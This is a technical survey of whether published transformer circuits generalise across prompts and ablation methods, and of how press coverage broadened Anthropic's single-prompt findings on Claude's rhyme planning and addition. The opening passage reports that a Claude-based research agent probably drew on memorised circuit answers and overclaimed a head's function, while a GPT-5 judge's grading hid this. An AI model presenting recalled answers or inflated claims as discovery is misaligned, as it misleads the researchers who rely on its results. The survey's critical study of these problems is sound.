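Correct labels matter more when researchers use them to grade AI systems. Haklay and colleagues built a research agent on Claude Opus 4.1, a language model Anthropic released in 2025, and tested whether the agent could match human explanations of six published circuits. Two of the six were for IOI, one in GPT-2 small and one in Pythia-160M.

The agent received 20 prompts and a list of the circuit's components. For each component, it proposed three to five hypotheses, chose experiments such as activation patching, and revised the hypotheses based on the results. It then described what the component does. OpenAI's GPT-5 matched each description to one of the published ones, and the score was the share of components matched correctly.

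The agent seemed competitive with the human experts. But when Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the IOI circuit, without letting it run experiments or search the web, it listed the classes of heads, their functions and their exact locations. GPT-5 also showed signs of recalling the circuit, so the training data for both the system being graded and the judge probably included the answers.

The answer that Haklay and colleagues print correctly lists the three name movers and four S-inhibition heads. But it lists five duplicate-token heads, whereas the original paper has three, and it also labels one of the two extra heads a previous-token head. These mistakes are hard to spot because the layer and head numbers look as precise as the correct ones. The answer also leaves out GPT-2 small and the templates, so it reads as a description of the circuit for this task in any model.

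The agent's ordinary work did not reveal this. Claude never said that it recognised the task, most of its explanations did not use the paper's terms, and its results contained errors. The clearest sign came from a simpler system, in which Claude received a fixed set of results and wrote its explanation in one go. It used the phrase "name mover", which comes from the IOI paper, for head 9 in layer 9.

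To find out how much the systems relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the experimental results they received:

result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

Claude's performance hardly changed at moderate levels of noise but fell sharply once α exceeded 0.7. Claude knew the layer and number of every head it studied, so if it were simply looking up each head in its memory, the noise should have made little difference. The sharp fall rules out simple lookup. The stable performance at moderate noise is ambiguous, because Claude may have filled gaps from memory or the real pattern may still have been visible.

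A good score on IOI is therefore weak evidence that an agent can discover a circuit nobody has described. The problem is hard to avoid because few well-studied circuits are available to test on. Claude could often guess an explanation close to the published one even for circuits it didn't seem to recognise.

The answer key also has faults. In the Pythia-160M version of IOI, earlier researchers had labelled one component a previous-token head, but Haklay and colleagues found that on 150 passages of ordinary text it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. An agent that rejected the label for this reason would lose marks. For GPT-2 small, the key contains 18 heads in six groups instead of 26 in seven. It omits the eight backup name movers, the heads that most complicate the published explanation.

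This kind of grading also does little to discourage overclaiming. In the example that Haklay and colleagues print, the agent tried sentences well outside the original templates, such as "Sarah talked to" and one about a company and its client. It then concluded that head 9 in layer 9 is a "human recipient identification" mechanism that works specifically in social situations. This overstates what the head understands and misses some of what it can copy, since the same paper's appendix lists the head in another published GPT-2 small circuit, where it copies capital letters to complete acronyms. But the judge only had to pick the closest published description, and could still match a head that promotes the recipient's name to "name mover".

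Haklay and colleagues propose a second test that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's predictions. They measured this for every pair of heads and scored how well a grouping keeps interchangeable heads together, on a scale from −1 to 1. The published IOI groups scored 0.21, random groups averaged −0.28 and the agent's groups averaged 0.03. The human classification therefore reflects real similarities between heads, at least on the 40 IOI prompts used for the swaps. Memorised descriptions can still help an agent produce a good grouping, though. The score also depends only on which heads are grouped together, so a system that grouped them correctly but described them as a general mechanism for understanding social life would score the same as one that described them accurately.

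## 2023–2026: Tests of published circuits on other prompts

An account of a circuit may be true even if it omits the prompt templates used to find it. A writer who presented the IOI circuit as GPT-2 small's general method would have been correct, though careless, if the model handled every sentence about giving as it handles "John gave a drink to". Researchers have since tested several published circuits on new prompts and with new kinds of ablation. Their conclusions range from finding that a circuit generalises "surprisingly well" to doubting that a task has a single circuit.

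These verdicts are hard to compare because "the circuit generalises" can mean three things:

- Overlap of parts: a new search, run on the new prompts, picks out the same components or connections.
- Transfer of function: the old circuit, unchanged, reproduces or controls the model's behaviour on the new prompts.
- Agreement with the algorithm: the steps that researchers inferred from the old prompts correctly predict what the model does on the new ones.

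Passing one test doesn't guarantee passing another. A calculator uses all the same parts to add and to multiply, even though the algorithms differ. Two calculators with different chips can also give the same sums.

### When both names occur twice

The IOI circuit is the best place to see the three meanings come apart. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, took up the case that Wang and colleagues had left open, where both names occur twice and the published steps give no answer. Nainani and colleagues wrote two variants of the usual sentence and generated 200 prompts for each version:

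| Version | Prompt | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| DoubleIO | The same, with "Mary was happy" added before John gives the drink | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| TripleIO | As in DoubleIO, with "Mary sat on a bench" added as well | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

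Faithfulness here is the circuit's logit difference divided by the full model's, so a perfect match scores 1. A score well above 1 is as much a failure as one well below it. For DoubleIO, faithfulness is 2.722 / 2.118 = 1.285.

The full model performed fairly well on DoubleIO. Its logit difference was 2.118, which makes "Mary" about eight times as probable as "John". Wang and colleagues had measured a difference of only 1.23 on similar sentences, so the size of the drop depends a lot on the wording.

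The circuit outperformed the model it was meant to explain on sentences designed to make the circuit's published steps fail. On TripleIO, its logit difference was more than 2.5 times the model's.

Nainani and colleagues traced this to the test itself. The test ablates everything outside the circuit, and the IOI circuit specifies word positions as well as heads. It lets the duplicate-token heads work at the second "John" but not at other words, because the paths from other words had little effect in the original sentences. In DoubleIO, that ablation also wipes out the signal that "Mary" has occurred before. The rest follows:

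1. The duplicate-token and induction heads register only that "John" is a repeat.
2. The S-inhibition heads therefore steer the name movers away from "John" alone.
3. The name movers copy "Mary".

So the ablation in effect supplies the right answer. Nainani and colleagues call this "S2 Hacking", after the label for the second mention of the subject. It can't happen in the original sentences, where only one name is repeated.

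In the full model, one S-inhibition head (head 6 in layer 8) divides its attention about equally between the second "John" and the second "Mary", whereas in the isolated circuit it gives "John" more than twice as much attention as "Mary". Two other S-inhibition heads attend much more strongly to "John" even in the full model, which may be why GPT-2 small still usually ranks the right name higher.

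To find a circuit that behaves like the model, the team restored the paths from the extra mentions of "Mary". This added ten connections to the original 110 for DoubleIO and twenty for TripleIO. The enlarged circuits had logit differences of 1.621 and 0.974, or 77% and 79% of the full model's. The added connections made the circuit a better description of the model because they made it worse at the task.

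All 26 heads stayed in both new circuits, a 100% overlap. The overlap of connections was 110/120 (92%) in DoubleIO and 110/130 (85%) in TripleIO. This is good evidence that GPT-2 small reuses the same heads. The team also repeated the path patching on the new sentences and found that the same name movers and S-inhibition heads were the most important. However, the 100% overlap is partly due to the procedure, which starts from the old circuit and adds to it, and it doesn't show that each of the 26 heads is still needed.

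On these sentences, the old circuit no longer reproduces the model's behavior. Adding "Mary was happy" makes the three steps fail, so it is wrong to retell them as GPT-2 small's general method for finding indirect objects. Tests so far do support the claim that the model reuses the circuit's heads in slightly different sentences.

In the body of their paper, Nainani and colleagues attribute the circuit's success on the harder sentences to the ablation. Their abstract describes the circuit as generalising even to prompts "where the original algorithm should fail", so someone who reads only the abstract could think that the published circuit really solves those sentences.

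Nainani and colleagues offered a partial explanation of how the model chooses between two repeated names. Both the model and the DoubleIO circuit do better when the receiver's name comes first. One previous-token head attends much more to whichever name appears first, so it may help determine which name the later heads suppress. They left a fuller explanation to future work.

In August 2026 a member of an online forum tried a smaller change, putting the receiver's name into a place name. For example, John and Mary might go to "Mary Park" in one sentence and "Cedar Park" in its pair. Over 128 such pairs, built from 8 templates and 16 pairs of names, the extra name lowered the logit difference by 0.23 on average, compared with about 1.37 in DoubleIO. The share of sentences where the right name scored higher fell from 95.4% to 94.5%.

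The duplicate-token heads responded to the extra name, giving more than half of their attention to the earlier "Mary", but most S-inhibition heads still attended to the second "John". If that is right, detecting a repeated name is not enough to suppress it. The experiment involved no patching, so it can't show which component preserves the correct answer. The design also can't separate the effect of the difference between a park and a person from the effect of the extra name's position in the sentence.

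### Worst cases on the original templates

In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found that a circuit can also fail on the kind of prompt used to find it. They looked for the inputs on which a circuit's output differs most from the full model's, rather than measuring its average performance. They tested the IOI and greater-than circuits in GPT-2 small and a "docstring" circuit in a four-layer attention-only model. The docstring circuit predicts which parameter of a Python function the documentation will describe next.

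They compared the whole prediction instead of two logits, using a standard measure called the KL divergence:

D = Σ M(t) × log(M(t) / C(t))

The sum runs over every token t in the vocabulary, M(t) is the probability the full model gives to t, and C(t) is the probability the circuit gives to t. The result is 0 if the two predictions are identical and grows as they become more different.

For the ablation, they replaced outputs outside the circuit with outputs from another prompt of a similar form. For each task, they drew 1,000 test prompts and 1,000 replacement prompts and paired every test prompt with every replacement, giving a million pairs. In a second round, they chose replacements the way the original datasets had, so that an IOI sentence and its replacement had the same place and object.

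| Circuit | Average, any replacement | 99th percentile, any replacement | Worst, any replacement | Average, matched replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 | 0.59 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 | 1.38 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 | 0.08 |

The circuit did worst on an ordinary IOI sentence: "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The full model's top prediction was "Tiffany", and the circuit's was "them". In the replacement sentence, Samuel and Adam go to the garden and Daniel gives a drink to someone. "Them" naturally completes that sentence, so information from components outside the circuit shaped the prediction.

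This test is harder than the one Wang and colleagues used, since a circuit that predicts "them" might still rank "Tiffany" above "Sean". The large averages for unmatched replacements therefore make the conflict with the original claim look larger than it is. With matched replacements, the IOI average fell to 0.59, but the worst case was still more than 15 standard deviations above that average. In some of the worst matched cases, the circuit confidently repeated the giver's name, which is also a failure on the original measure.

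uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed that the worst IOI cases often involved romantic objects and suggested that other parts of the model become active in such sentences. This fits the remark by Wang and colleagues that their circuit left out the object's meaning. The evidence in the list of the ten worst pairs is thin, though. Six involve a kiss or a necklace, but the other four involve a basketball, and the dataset has only eight objects. In all ten, the right answer is a name usually given to women, while the replacement sentence has only names usually given to men. Gender could therefore explain the list about as well as romance.

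The docstring failures had a more obvious pattern. Seven of the ten worst pairs used the same replacement function, which had a parameter called "file". In all seven, the circuit predicted "file", although the function in the test prompt had no such parameter.

The greater-than circuit held up much better. Even in its ten worst cases, its top answer was the same as the model's. In the worst case, the starting year was 1694, which leaves only five valid endings, while the replacement prompt had a year ending in 01, which allows almost any, so a large divergence is unsurprising. These tests give good support for the claim that the circuit works for the various events and years in its template, but they can't show that it works for prices or ages.

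### How the ablation changes the result

The gap between matched and unmatched replacements is one example of a wider problem. Miller and colleagues list six choices that researchers make when they test a circuit by ablation:

- the size of the parts, from single neurons to whole layers;
- whether to ablate components, connections or complete paths through the model;
- what to put in place of the original values;
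- which word positions to ablate;
- whether to start from the normal prompt and remove information or start from a contrasting prompt and restore it;
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else.

These choices can change what a score means. If a researcher runs the model on a contrasting prompt and restores the circuit's outputs from the normal prompt, the restored information can spread along connections outside the circuit. If the researcher instead runs the normal prompt and ablates every connection outside the circuit, information can travel only along the circuit's connections. Both tests compare the result with the full model's, and researchers could report either as faithfulness, but the second test is stricter.

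Wang and colleagues described the IOI circuit as connections between specific heads, but they measured its 87% score by ablating whole heads. A head left in the circuit can then influence every later head in the circuit, including those the diagram doesn't connect it to. Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit's scores were highly sensitive to such choices of ablation method, with similar results for the docstring circuit and a circuit for recalling which sport an athlete plays.

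*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested circuits for copying in two ways. The lenient test let every component in the circuit send its output anywhere, while the strict test allowed only the connections that the search had selected. Accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher in the lenient test than in the strict one. The paper also cites Shi and colleagues (2024) as part of the evidence that many published circuits fail strict tests of whether they are both sufficient and necessary for a behaviour.

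Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly determines the task a circuit has to perform. On DoubleIO prompts, for example, the same ablation that is nearly harmless on the original sentences makes a hard choice between two repeated names easy. Testing a circuit on new prompts can therefore also change its task, which a researcher who reports only the score would miss.

### Do different templates use different circuits?

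Three papers from 2026 looked at how circuits vary with the input, and at first sight they contradict each other. The least encouraging is by Wu and colleagues, who found two groups of agreement templates whose circuits shared almost no connections in GPT-2 small. To get this result they searched for a separate circuit for each of 1,000 sentences and compared the circuits in pairs:

overlap = connections in both circuits / connections in either circuit

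The score runs from 0 to 1. Overlap was substantial within each group of templates, so the near-zero overlap between the groups is unlikely to be only noise in the search. The team also found that circuits varied by template in Pythia-160M and on the IOI and greater-than tasks.

In an appendix, Wu and colleagues show what can happen when someone uses a circuit on the wrong sentence. They took the circuits for "The senators like to watch television shows and" and "The teachers the parent". The circuits had 712 and 754 connections and an overlap of 0.126. For each sentence the team measured the probability of verbs with the right number minus the probability of verbs with the wrong number:

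| Sentence | Full model | Its own circuit | The other sentence's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The senators like to watch television shows and | 0.353 | 0.336 | 0.257 |
| The teachers the parent | 0.120 | 0.072 | −0.224 |

The circuit from the first sentence reversed the model's preference on the second, but the circuit from the second sentence preserved nearly three quarters of the preference on the first. The overlap between two circuits is the same in both directions, so it can't predict this difference. Wu and colleagues present the pair as a single case, so their result doesn't show how common such reversals are.

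Low overlap between two circuits is also hard to interpret without knowing how much circuits differ when nothing important has changed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* provides that comparison. It tested five Pythia models on copying from a random sequence. After A B C D, some other words and then A B C again, the model should predict D. The researchers drew the words from four bands based on their frequency in the training text, and added a mixed condition as a control. They searched for a circuit three separate times in each condition on each model, which gave 75 circuits.

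In Pythia-1.4b, circuits from different frequency bands had an average overlap of 0.366, compared with 0.385 for repeated searches within the same band. Most of the variation therefore came from the search rather than from differences in how the model copies rare and common words. The difference between the two averages was small in all five models, from 0.013 to 0.032, but statistically reliable.

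The researchers then tested whether the differing parts had different functions. They added the connections that the search had selected for only one band to the core shared by all conditions. These connections helped the other bands 81% to 97% as much as their own, depending on the model, whereas specialised connections should have helped mainly their own band. In the four larger models, connections that appeared in most conditions were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

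The paper calls this "phantom specialization" because the circuits look specialised but do nearly the same work. To check the method, the researchers also trained small models to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. The same procedure found a difference in function in those models, so it can detect one.

The circuits were not fully interchangeable in every case. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits found on rarer words reached 92.1% accuracy on more common ones, but circuits found on more common words reached only 71.7% on rarer ones. This is probably because the circuits for rarer words were larger and contained many of the connections used by the circuits for more common words.

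These results don't refute Wu and colleagues, because changing the template may change what the model has to do, whereas changing how common the words are leaves the sentence structure the same. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* repeated its main tests on subject–verb agreement and found the same pattern, but again varied only the frequency of the nouns and kept the construction fixed. The paper cautions against inferring different mechanisms from different parts. It remains unknown whether the two groups of circuits in GPT-2 small compute agreement in different ways.

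Yao and colleagues came at the question from the other side. They kept one small circuit, found on sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet", and tested whether it controlled Pythia-1b's choice of verb elsewhere:

| Sentences | Drop in preference after ablation | Shift towards the other verb form after patching |
|---|---|---|
| Original pattern | 78% | 83% |
| Relative clause with the first noun as its subject | 86% | 89% |
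| Relative clause with the first noun as its object | 76% | 80% |
| No distracting noun | 67% | 78% |
| Wikipedia sentences | 73% | 82% |

The ablations used average outputs recalculated on each new set of sentences. The table's finding that the same components matter in each set therefore doesn't depend on their average outputs staying the same.

They also made six small changes to the original pattern. Five of them, such as adding an adjective or an opening phrase, left the effect of patching between 81% and 88%. Adding an adverb after the second noun cut it to 42%. Patching then weakened the model's preference for the original verb form but didn't reverse it, whereas swapping the subject did. Yao and colleagues suggest that the neurons at the end of the circuit may work only when the verb comes right after a noun phrase. If so, the attention head might still pass on information about grammatical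 number, which different neurons might then use.

The effect of patching outputs from one sentence pattern into another again depended on the direction. Outputs from the three longer patterns shifted the choice of verb by 85% to 93% in simple sentences with no distracting noun. Outputs from the simple sentences shifted it by only 53% to 59% in the longer patterns.

This may help reconcile the agreement studies. In "The teachers the parent", the noun that determines the next verb is the last word, so the model doesn't have to carry its number forward from an earlier word. In "The keys to the cabinet", it has to carry the number past another noun. A circuit whose main part is a head that carries number forward should be more useful in the second kind of sentence. Wu and colleagues mixed both kinds, whereas Yao and colleagues mostly tested the second and got their weakest results in the table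 on sentences without a distracting noun. But the teams also used different models and methods, so settling the matter would require testing both kinds of circuit on the same model.

Of the three results, the one for Pythia-1b best supports a general retelling. A writer can cite a direct test for the claim that the circuit controls verb agreement in a range of English sentences, but nothing here supports the same claim about GPT-2 small. Even for Pythia-1b, "agreement in English" is too broad because of the adverb.

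### What counts as the same circuit

Even the overlap of parts can be measured in more than one way. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs. They generated the proofs from fixed rules, so they knew which steps each problem combined, and they varied names and irrelevant premises at random. They compared circuits from an ordinary model with circuits from one whose training forced 75% of its weights to zero.

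The overlap between the two models' circuits was low when measured by groups of connections, and sometimes close to what a random choice would give. It was much higher when measured by the ten highest-scoring attention heads from the same circuits. One could report either that the two models solve proofs with different circuits or that they share most of the important heads.

The second conclusion was fragile because many heads had equal scores and a fixed rule decided which of them made the top ten. Suppose two models have 100 heads each. In each model, two heads are important and the other 98 score zero, and the important heads differ between the models. If the rule breaks ties by head number, the two top-ten lists can share eight heads even though the models have no important head in common. If it breaks ties at random, the lists will share about one. When Sheng and Fu randomised the ties,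 the overlap of heads also fell sharply.

Their proof task is artificial, and they know of no single correct way to compare circuits. But the lesson applies to figures like the 100% for DoubleIO, which is based on counting heads and falls to 92% when connections are counted instead. The choice hardly affects the conclusion there, but it determines the conclusion in the comparison by Sheng and Fu.

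Comparing circuits for unrelated tasks can also help. Wu and colleagues studied models trained on computer code with most of their weights held at zero, hoping they might use one circuit for all templates of a task. As the models became sparser, circuits for different templates overlapped more, but so did circuits for different tasks, and for one of the two tasks the increase was comparable. The team therefore couldn't tell whether the models had merged several methods into one or packed more unrelated work into fewer parts.

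### Overlap as a predictor of success

Despite these problems, the overlap of parts can still be informative. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (de Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) used it to predict when a model that can solve "44 + 22 =" will also solve "forty-four plus twenty-two equals". The study tested 13 models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on the same 2,000 sums written in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words.

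To find the circuits, they paired each sum with a version that swapped plus and minus. They then estimated how much each neuron contributed to the model's preference for its answer to the original sum over its answer to the swapped one. They used the model's own answers, right or wrong, because using the correct answers would have meant searching for the circuit the model should use instead of the one it does use. They counted the top 1% of neurons in each format as the circuit for that format.

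| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the circuit for digits | Correlation between overlap and accuracy across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – | – |
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) |

An overlap of 0.145 means that the two circuits share about a quarter of their neurons. Two random selections of 1% of the neurons would overlap by only about 0.005. In every model, the circuit for digits overlapped most with the circuit for English, then Spanish, then Italian.

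With only 13 models, the correlations could arise because more capable models are more accurate in English and also happen to have more similar circuits. De Varda and colleagues therefore measured how strongly individual sums written in words engaged the neurons in each model's circuit for digits. Stronger engagement went with correct answers, and the relationship was significant in 12 of 13 models for English, 11 for Spanish and 9 for Italian. Patching those neurons confirmed that their causal effect also predicted which sums the model would solve.

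In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit measure explained 11.0% of the variation in correctness for English, about the same as a simpler measure, the model's uncertainty over its next token, which explained 11.9%. Uncertainty explained more than the circuit measure for Spanish (20.4% against 5.3%) and Italian (11.1% against 6.0%). The circuit measure added some information in all three languages, but uncertainty is the better choice for someone who only wants to predict errors.

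Activity in the circuit predicted failure better than success. The model almost always got a sum written in words wrong when the sum barely activated the neurons used for sums in digits. It was more likely to be right when those neurons activated strongly, but it still often failed. This makes sense if most correct answers require the shared neurons but those neurons aren't enough on their own.

The results show that the overlap of parts is useful in practice, even though De Varda and colleagues don't explain what the parts do. They warn that a model can use the same neurons for two formats without carrying out the same computation. Their evidence would support the claim that models that reuse more of their circuit for digits tend to do better on sums in English words, but not the broader claim that language models have a circuit for addition that works in any format.

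## 2025–2026: Single-prompt findings about Claude in research and the press

Most of the circuits described so far summarise what a model does on many similar prompts. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a method that produces a separate circuit for each prompt. They used it on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released the previous October. Each circuit explains only how the model chose one token after one prompt. The press soon reported two of the findings, on how Claude rhymes and how it adds, often as facts about Claude in general.

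### How to trace a single prompt

Single neurons make poor units for a circuit because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore trained a substitute for the model's neuron blocks. It consists of features, artificial units that are mostly inactive and often respond to one recognisable concept, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "it". The substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million of them. To explain a prediction, the researchers take four steps:

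1. Run Claude on the prompt and record where its attention heads attend. The substitute copies these patterns without explaining them.
2. Find the active features, and add a correction wherever the substitute's output differs from Claude's. The substitute now matches Claude exactly on this prompt.
3. Calculate how much each active feature adds to every later feature and to the score of the predicted token.
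4. Remove the features that matter least and group the rest by hand, under labels such as "say a capital".

The resulting diagram is an attribution graph. An arrow from a feature s to a later feature t has the size

contribution = activation of s × weight from s to t

and the contributions arriving at t add up to the signal that decides whether t becomes active. Step 4 usually removes about nine tenths of the features and costs about a fifth of the behaviour that the graph explains.

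The graph describes the substitute, which might reach Claude's answer through different steps. Without the corrections, their outputs can differ a lot. In a smaller, 18-layer model, the best substitute predicted the same next token as the original only half the time on test cases that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. The researchers therefore treat a graph as a hypothesis and test it on Claude itself by suppressing or boosting a group of features and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

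The method can't explain the attention patterns because the substitute copies them. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph shows that the prediction "Sally" comes from the earlier "Sally", but not how the model found that word, which is what induction heads explain. Ameisen and colleagues concede that older methods do better here. For the same reason, the graph for a multiple-choice question doesn't show how the model knows which answer is right.

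Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to a range of behaviours. They estimate that it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this is hard to quantify. The published cases are successes, which they call "undoubtedly a biased sample", and even these capture only a small part of what happens in the model. They describe the cases as "existence proofs", meaning evidence that a mechanism operates in certain contexts, though it may not operate in others.

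### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The team expected Claude to improvise, writing most of the line and choosing a rhyme only at the last word.

The graph pointed instead to the line break before the second line. Features for the rhyming sound were active at "it". At the line break they activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", and these later helped to produce "rabbit". To test this, the team changed features at the line break and measured how the model would complete "His hunger was like a starving". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives these results:

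| Change at the line break | Likeliest endings |
|---|---|
| None | "rabbit" 81%, "habit" 19% |
| Suppress "rabbit" | "habit" 95%, "rabbit" 2% |
| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit" | "crab, it" 7%, "rat" 6% |
| Suppress both and add "green" | "green" 17%, "gremlin green" 14%, "rat's green" 10% |
| Suppress the rhyming sound | "jaguar" 35%, "cobra" 21% |
| Replace the sound with "ee" | "chimpanzee" 42%, "flea" 10%, "monkey" 9% |

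Adding "green" at other tokens had no effect. The features also shaped the words before the ending. When the team suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that led naturally to "habit". Lindsey and colleagues use "planning" to mean that the model represents several possible endings in advance, and that changing the preferred one changes the line.

The evidence for this couplet is good, but most of the interventions set features to minus ten times a normal value instead of switching them off. An intervention this strong shows that a feature can change the line, but it is weaker evidence of how much the feature usually contributes. In another case study, Lindsey and colleagues take the need for strong interventions as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism.

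"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" also reports a test on a random sample of 25 poems. When features for "rabbit" or "green" were injected, Claude ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. That figure may be slightly too high, because one of the lines shown as a success ends in "hare" instead.

The 70% figure shows that Claude usually uses an ending supplied from outside. It doesn't measure how often Claude chooses an ending in advance by itself, which the paper addresses in a footnote. The team found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. In the other half, they couldn't tell whether the substitute lacked the right features or Claude wasn't planning.

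Another case study seems to show Claude answering without planning. The team asked the model to join the first letters of "Babies Outlive Mustard Block", and it answered "BOMB". In the graph, separate features promoted separate letters, and nothing represented the whole word before it appeared. The team concluded that the model had not planned the answer before writing it.

In their list of limitations, Lindsey and colleagues use poetry to illustrate the limits of their claims. They write that they show "a few specific examples in which planning appears to occur". They think planning is likely more widespread, but say they don't intend to claim that.

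### Adding two numbers

In the second case, Ameisen and colleagues traced the prompt "calc: 36+59=". On one path, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. On another, features for a final 6 and a final 9 lead to a feature for sums ending in 5. Claude's answer, 95, is the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. A third path works at a precision between those of the first two.

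The feature that responds to a final 6 plus a final 9 acts like an entry in an addition table. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs such a step. The signal that reaches a feature is a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers. If I(a, b) is the signal for a + b, then

I(1, 4) + I(2, 3) = I(1, 3) + I(2, 4)

because both sides contain the same four contributions. A feature that is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must therefore also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which don't add up to 5. No feature can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers, so something must come in between.

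When the team suppressed the features for the final 6, Claude answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. This left the rough path mostly intact, which supports the idea that the two paths are separate. By the same logic, suppressing the final 9 should have given 92, but Claude answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues report both results and warn readers to take such numerology "with a grain of salt".

The evidence for addition is much broader than the evidence for rhyming. The team recorded how each feature responded to all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and found the same structure in the 18-layer model. Lindsey and colleagues also found the "6 plus 9" feature active outside arithmetic problems. In a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped the model predict the year 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When they replaced it with a "9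 plus 9" feature, the prediction changed to 1998.

The interventions that both papers describe in detail still concern single prompts, and the 10,000 sums include only small whole numbers written in digits. For such sums, it is reasonable to say that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds by combining rough and exact calculations. The claim that it plans its rhymes should be qualified with at least "sometimes".

### Where "in this example" becomes "Claude plans ahead"

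The wording begins to broaden in the paper itself. In their discussion, Lindsey and colleagues call the couplet "a striking instance of Claude forming internally generated plans". In the next paragraph, they write that their examples illustrate that "models 'think ahead'" about their goals. This extends one instance in one model to models in general, a claim the paper's limitations section rules out.

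Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for the public, says that "Claude will plan what it will say many words ahead", and lists this among findings for which it claims "solid evidence". It qualifies the neighbouring findings, saying that Claude "sometimes" thinks in a space shared between languages and "on occasion" makes up an argument to agree with the user. The sentence about planning has no qualifier, though the next one explains that the evidence comes from poetry. In the couplet, "many words" refers to the seven words of the second line.

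Further down the page, the sentence "Instead, we found that Claude plans ahead" describes a habit in the present tense. The next sentence returns to the past tense to describe what Claude did before it started the second line.

"Claude plans ahead" has no stated scope, so calling it false would be too harsh. But a reader who doesn't know about the footnote has no reason to read it as "Claude sometimes plans ahead".

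VentureBeat covered the papers on the day they came out and interviewed Joshua Batson, one of the senior researchers. The article's second paragraph says, without naming Claude, that "these models" plan ahead when writing poetry. Batson said of planning, "This is probably happening all over the place". He said he would have guessed so before the research, but called this example the most compelling evidence his team had seen.

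Batson's comment is consistent with the paper, which also calls wider planning likely. He used the word "probably" and made clear that the evidence was an example, but VentureBeat's readers did not learn that the researchers had chosen not to make this claim in print.

TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* stays closer to the experiment by telling it as a story. It quotes both lines of the couplet and explains that the scientists had expected Claude to look for a rhyme only at the end. It then reports that "they observed Claude planning ahead", using the past tense, which ties the statement to one occasion.

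Other outlets also reported some of the finding's limits. The Decoder's headline, *Anthropic's "AI microscope" reveals how Claude plans ahead when generating poetry*, is broad, but the article's first sentence names Claude 3.5 Haiku and calls the view inside it "limited". TechSpot opens with how little anyone understands about language models in general, then reports that Anthropic has mapped "some of the inner workings" of the same model. Fortune (2025) also introduces the research with a general problem, businesses' reluctance to rely on models that nobody understands. Such introductions make a finding about one couplet look like part of the answer to a much larger question, even if every statement about the couplet is correct.

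*Language model mysteries revealed*, an item in the newsletter of the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports in one sentence that Anthropic's team discovered that Claude "plans ahead when writing poetry" and "uses parallel processing paths for mental math". Because the sentence presents both findings the same way, a reader can't tell that the math finding rests on thousands of sums, while the paper counts at most a few dozen poems for the planning finding.

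The table applies the five questions to the rhyme, including the online encyclopedia's article on neural network circuits:

| Account of the rhyme | Model | Prompts | Share and measure | Limits of the result | Strength of claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Couplet, 25 poems | 70% of injections, half of poems | Insight on a quarter of prompts | "Often" |
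| Anthropic, public summary | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Couplet | No | "A fraction of the total computation" | "Will plan" |
| VentureBeat | Claude 3.5 Haiku, but only in a quotation | One word of the couplet | No | "A fraction of the total computation" | "Plan ahead" |
| *Language model mysteries revealed* | "Claude" | "Poetry" | No | "Only capture part" | "Plans ahead" |
| Encyclopedia article | Claude 3.5 Haiku | "A line of poetry" | No | "Overwhelmingly large causal graph" | "Forms" plans |

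All four retellings acknowledge in some way that the explanation is incomplete, which is better than most of the retellings of the indirect-object circuit. But none gives the share of poems with planned words or the share of prompts on which the method worked.

The public summary probably explains the press coverage. Anthropic's summary includes the sentence about capturing a fraction of the computation, which VentureBeat quotes word for word, but omits the other two figures. Without "a quarter of the prompts," readers learn that each explanation has gaps but not that they are seeing only the cases that worked. They could reasonably suppose that the researchers had picked a few poems at random and found planning in all of them.

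### How the addition case was retold

The public summary understates the evidence for addition. Anthropic writes that Claude "employs multiple computational paths that work in parallel" and gives 36 + 59 as its only example. The summary omits the 10,000 sums and the second model, and it describes only two paths, one for the rough size and one for the last digit. The graph has three paths, and each is a simplification. In the 18-layer model, 2,931 features play a noticeable part in adding two-digit numbers.

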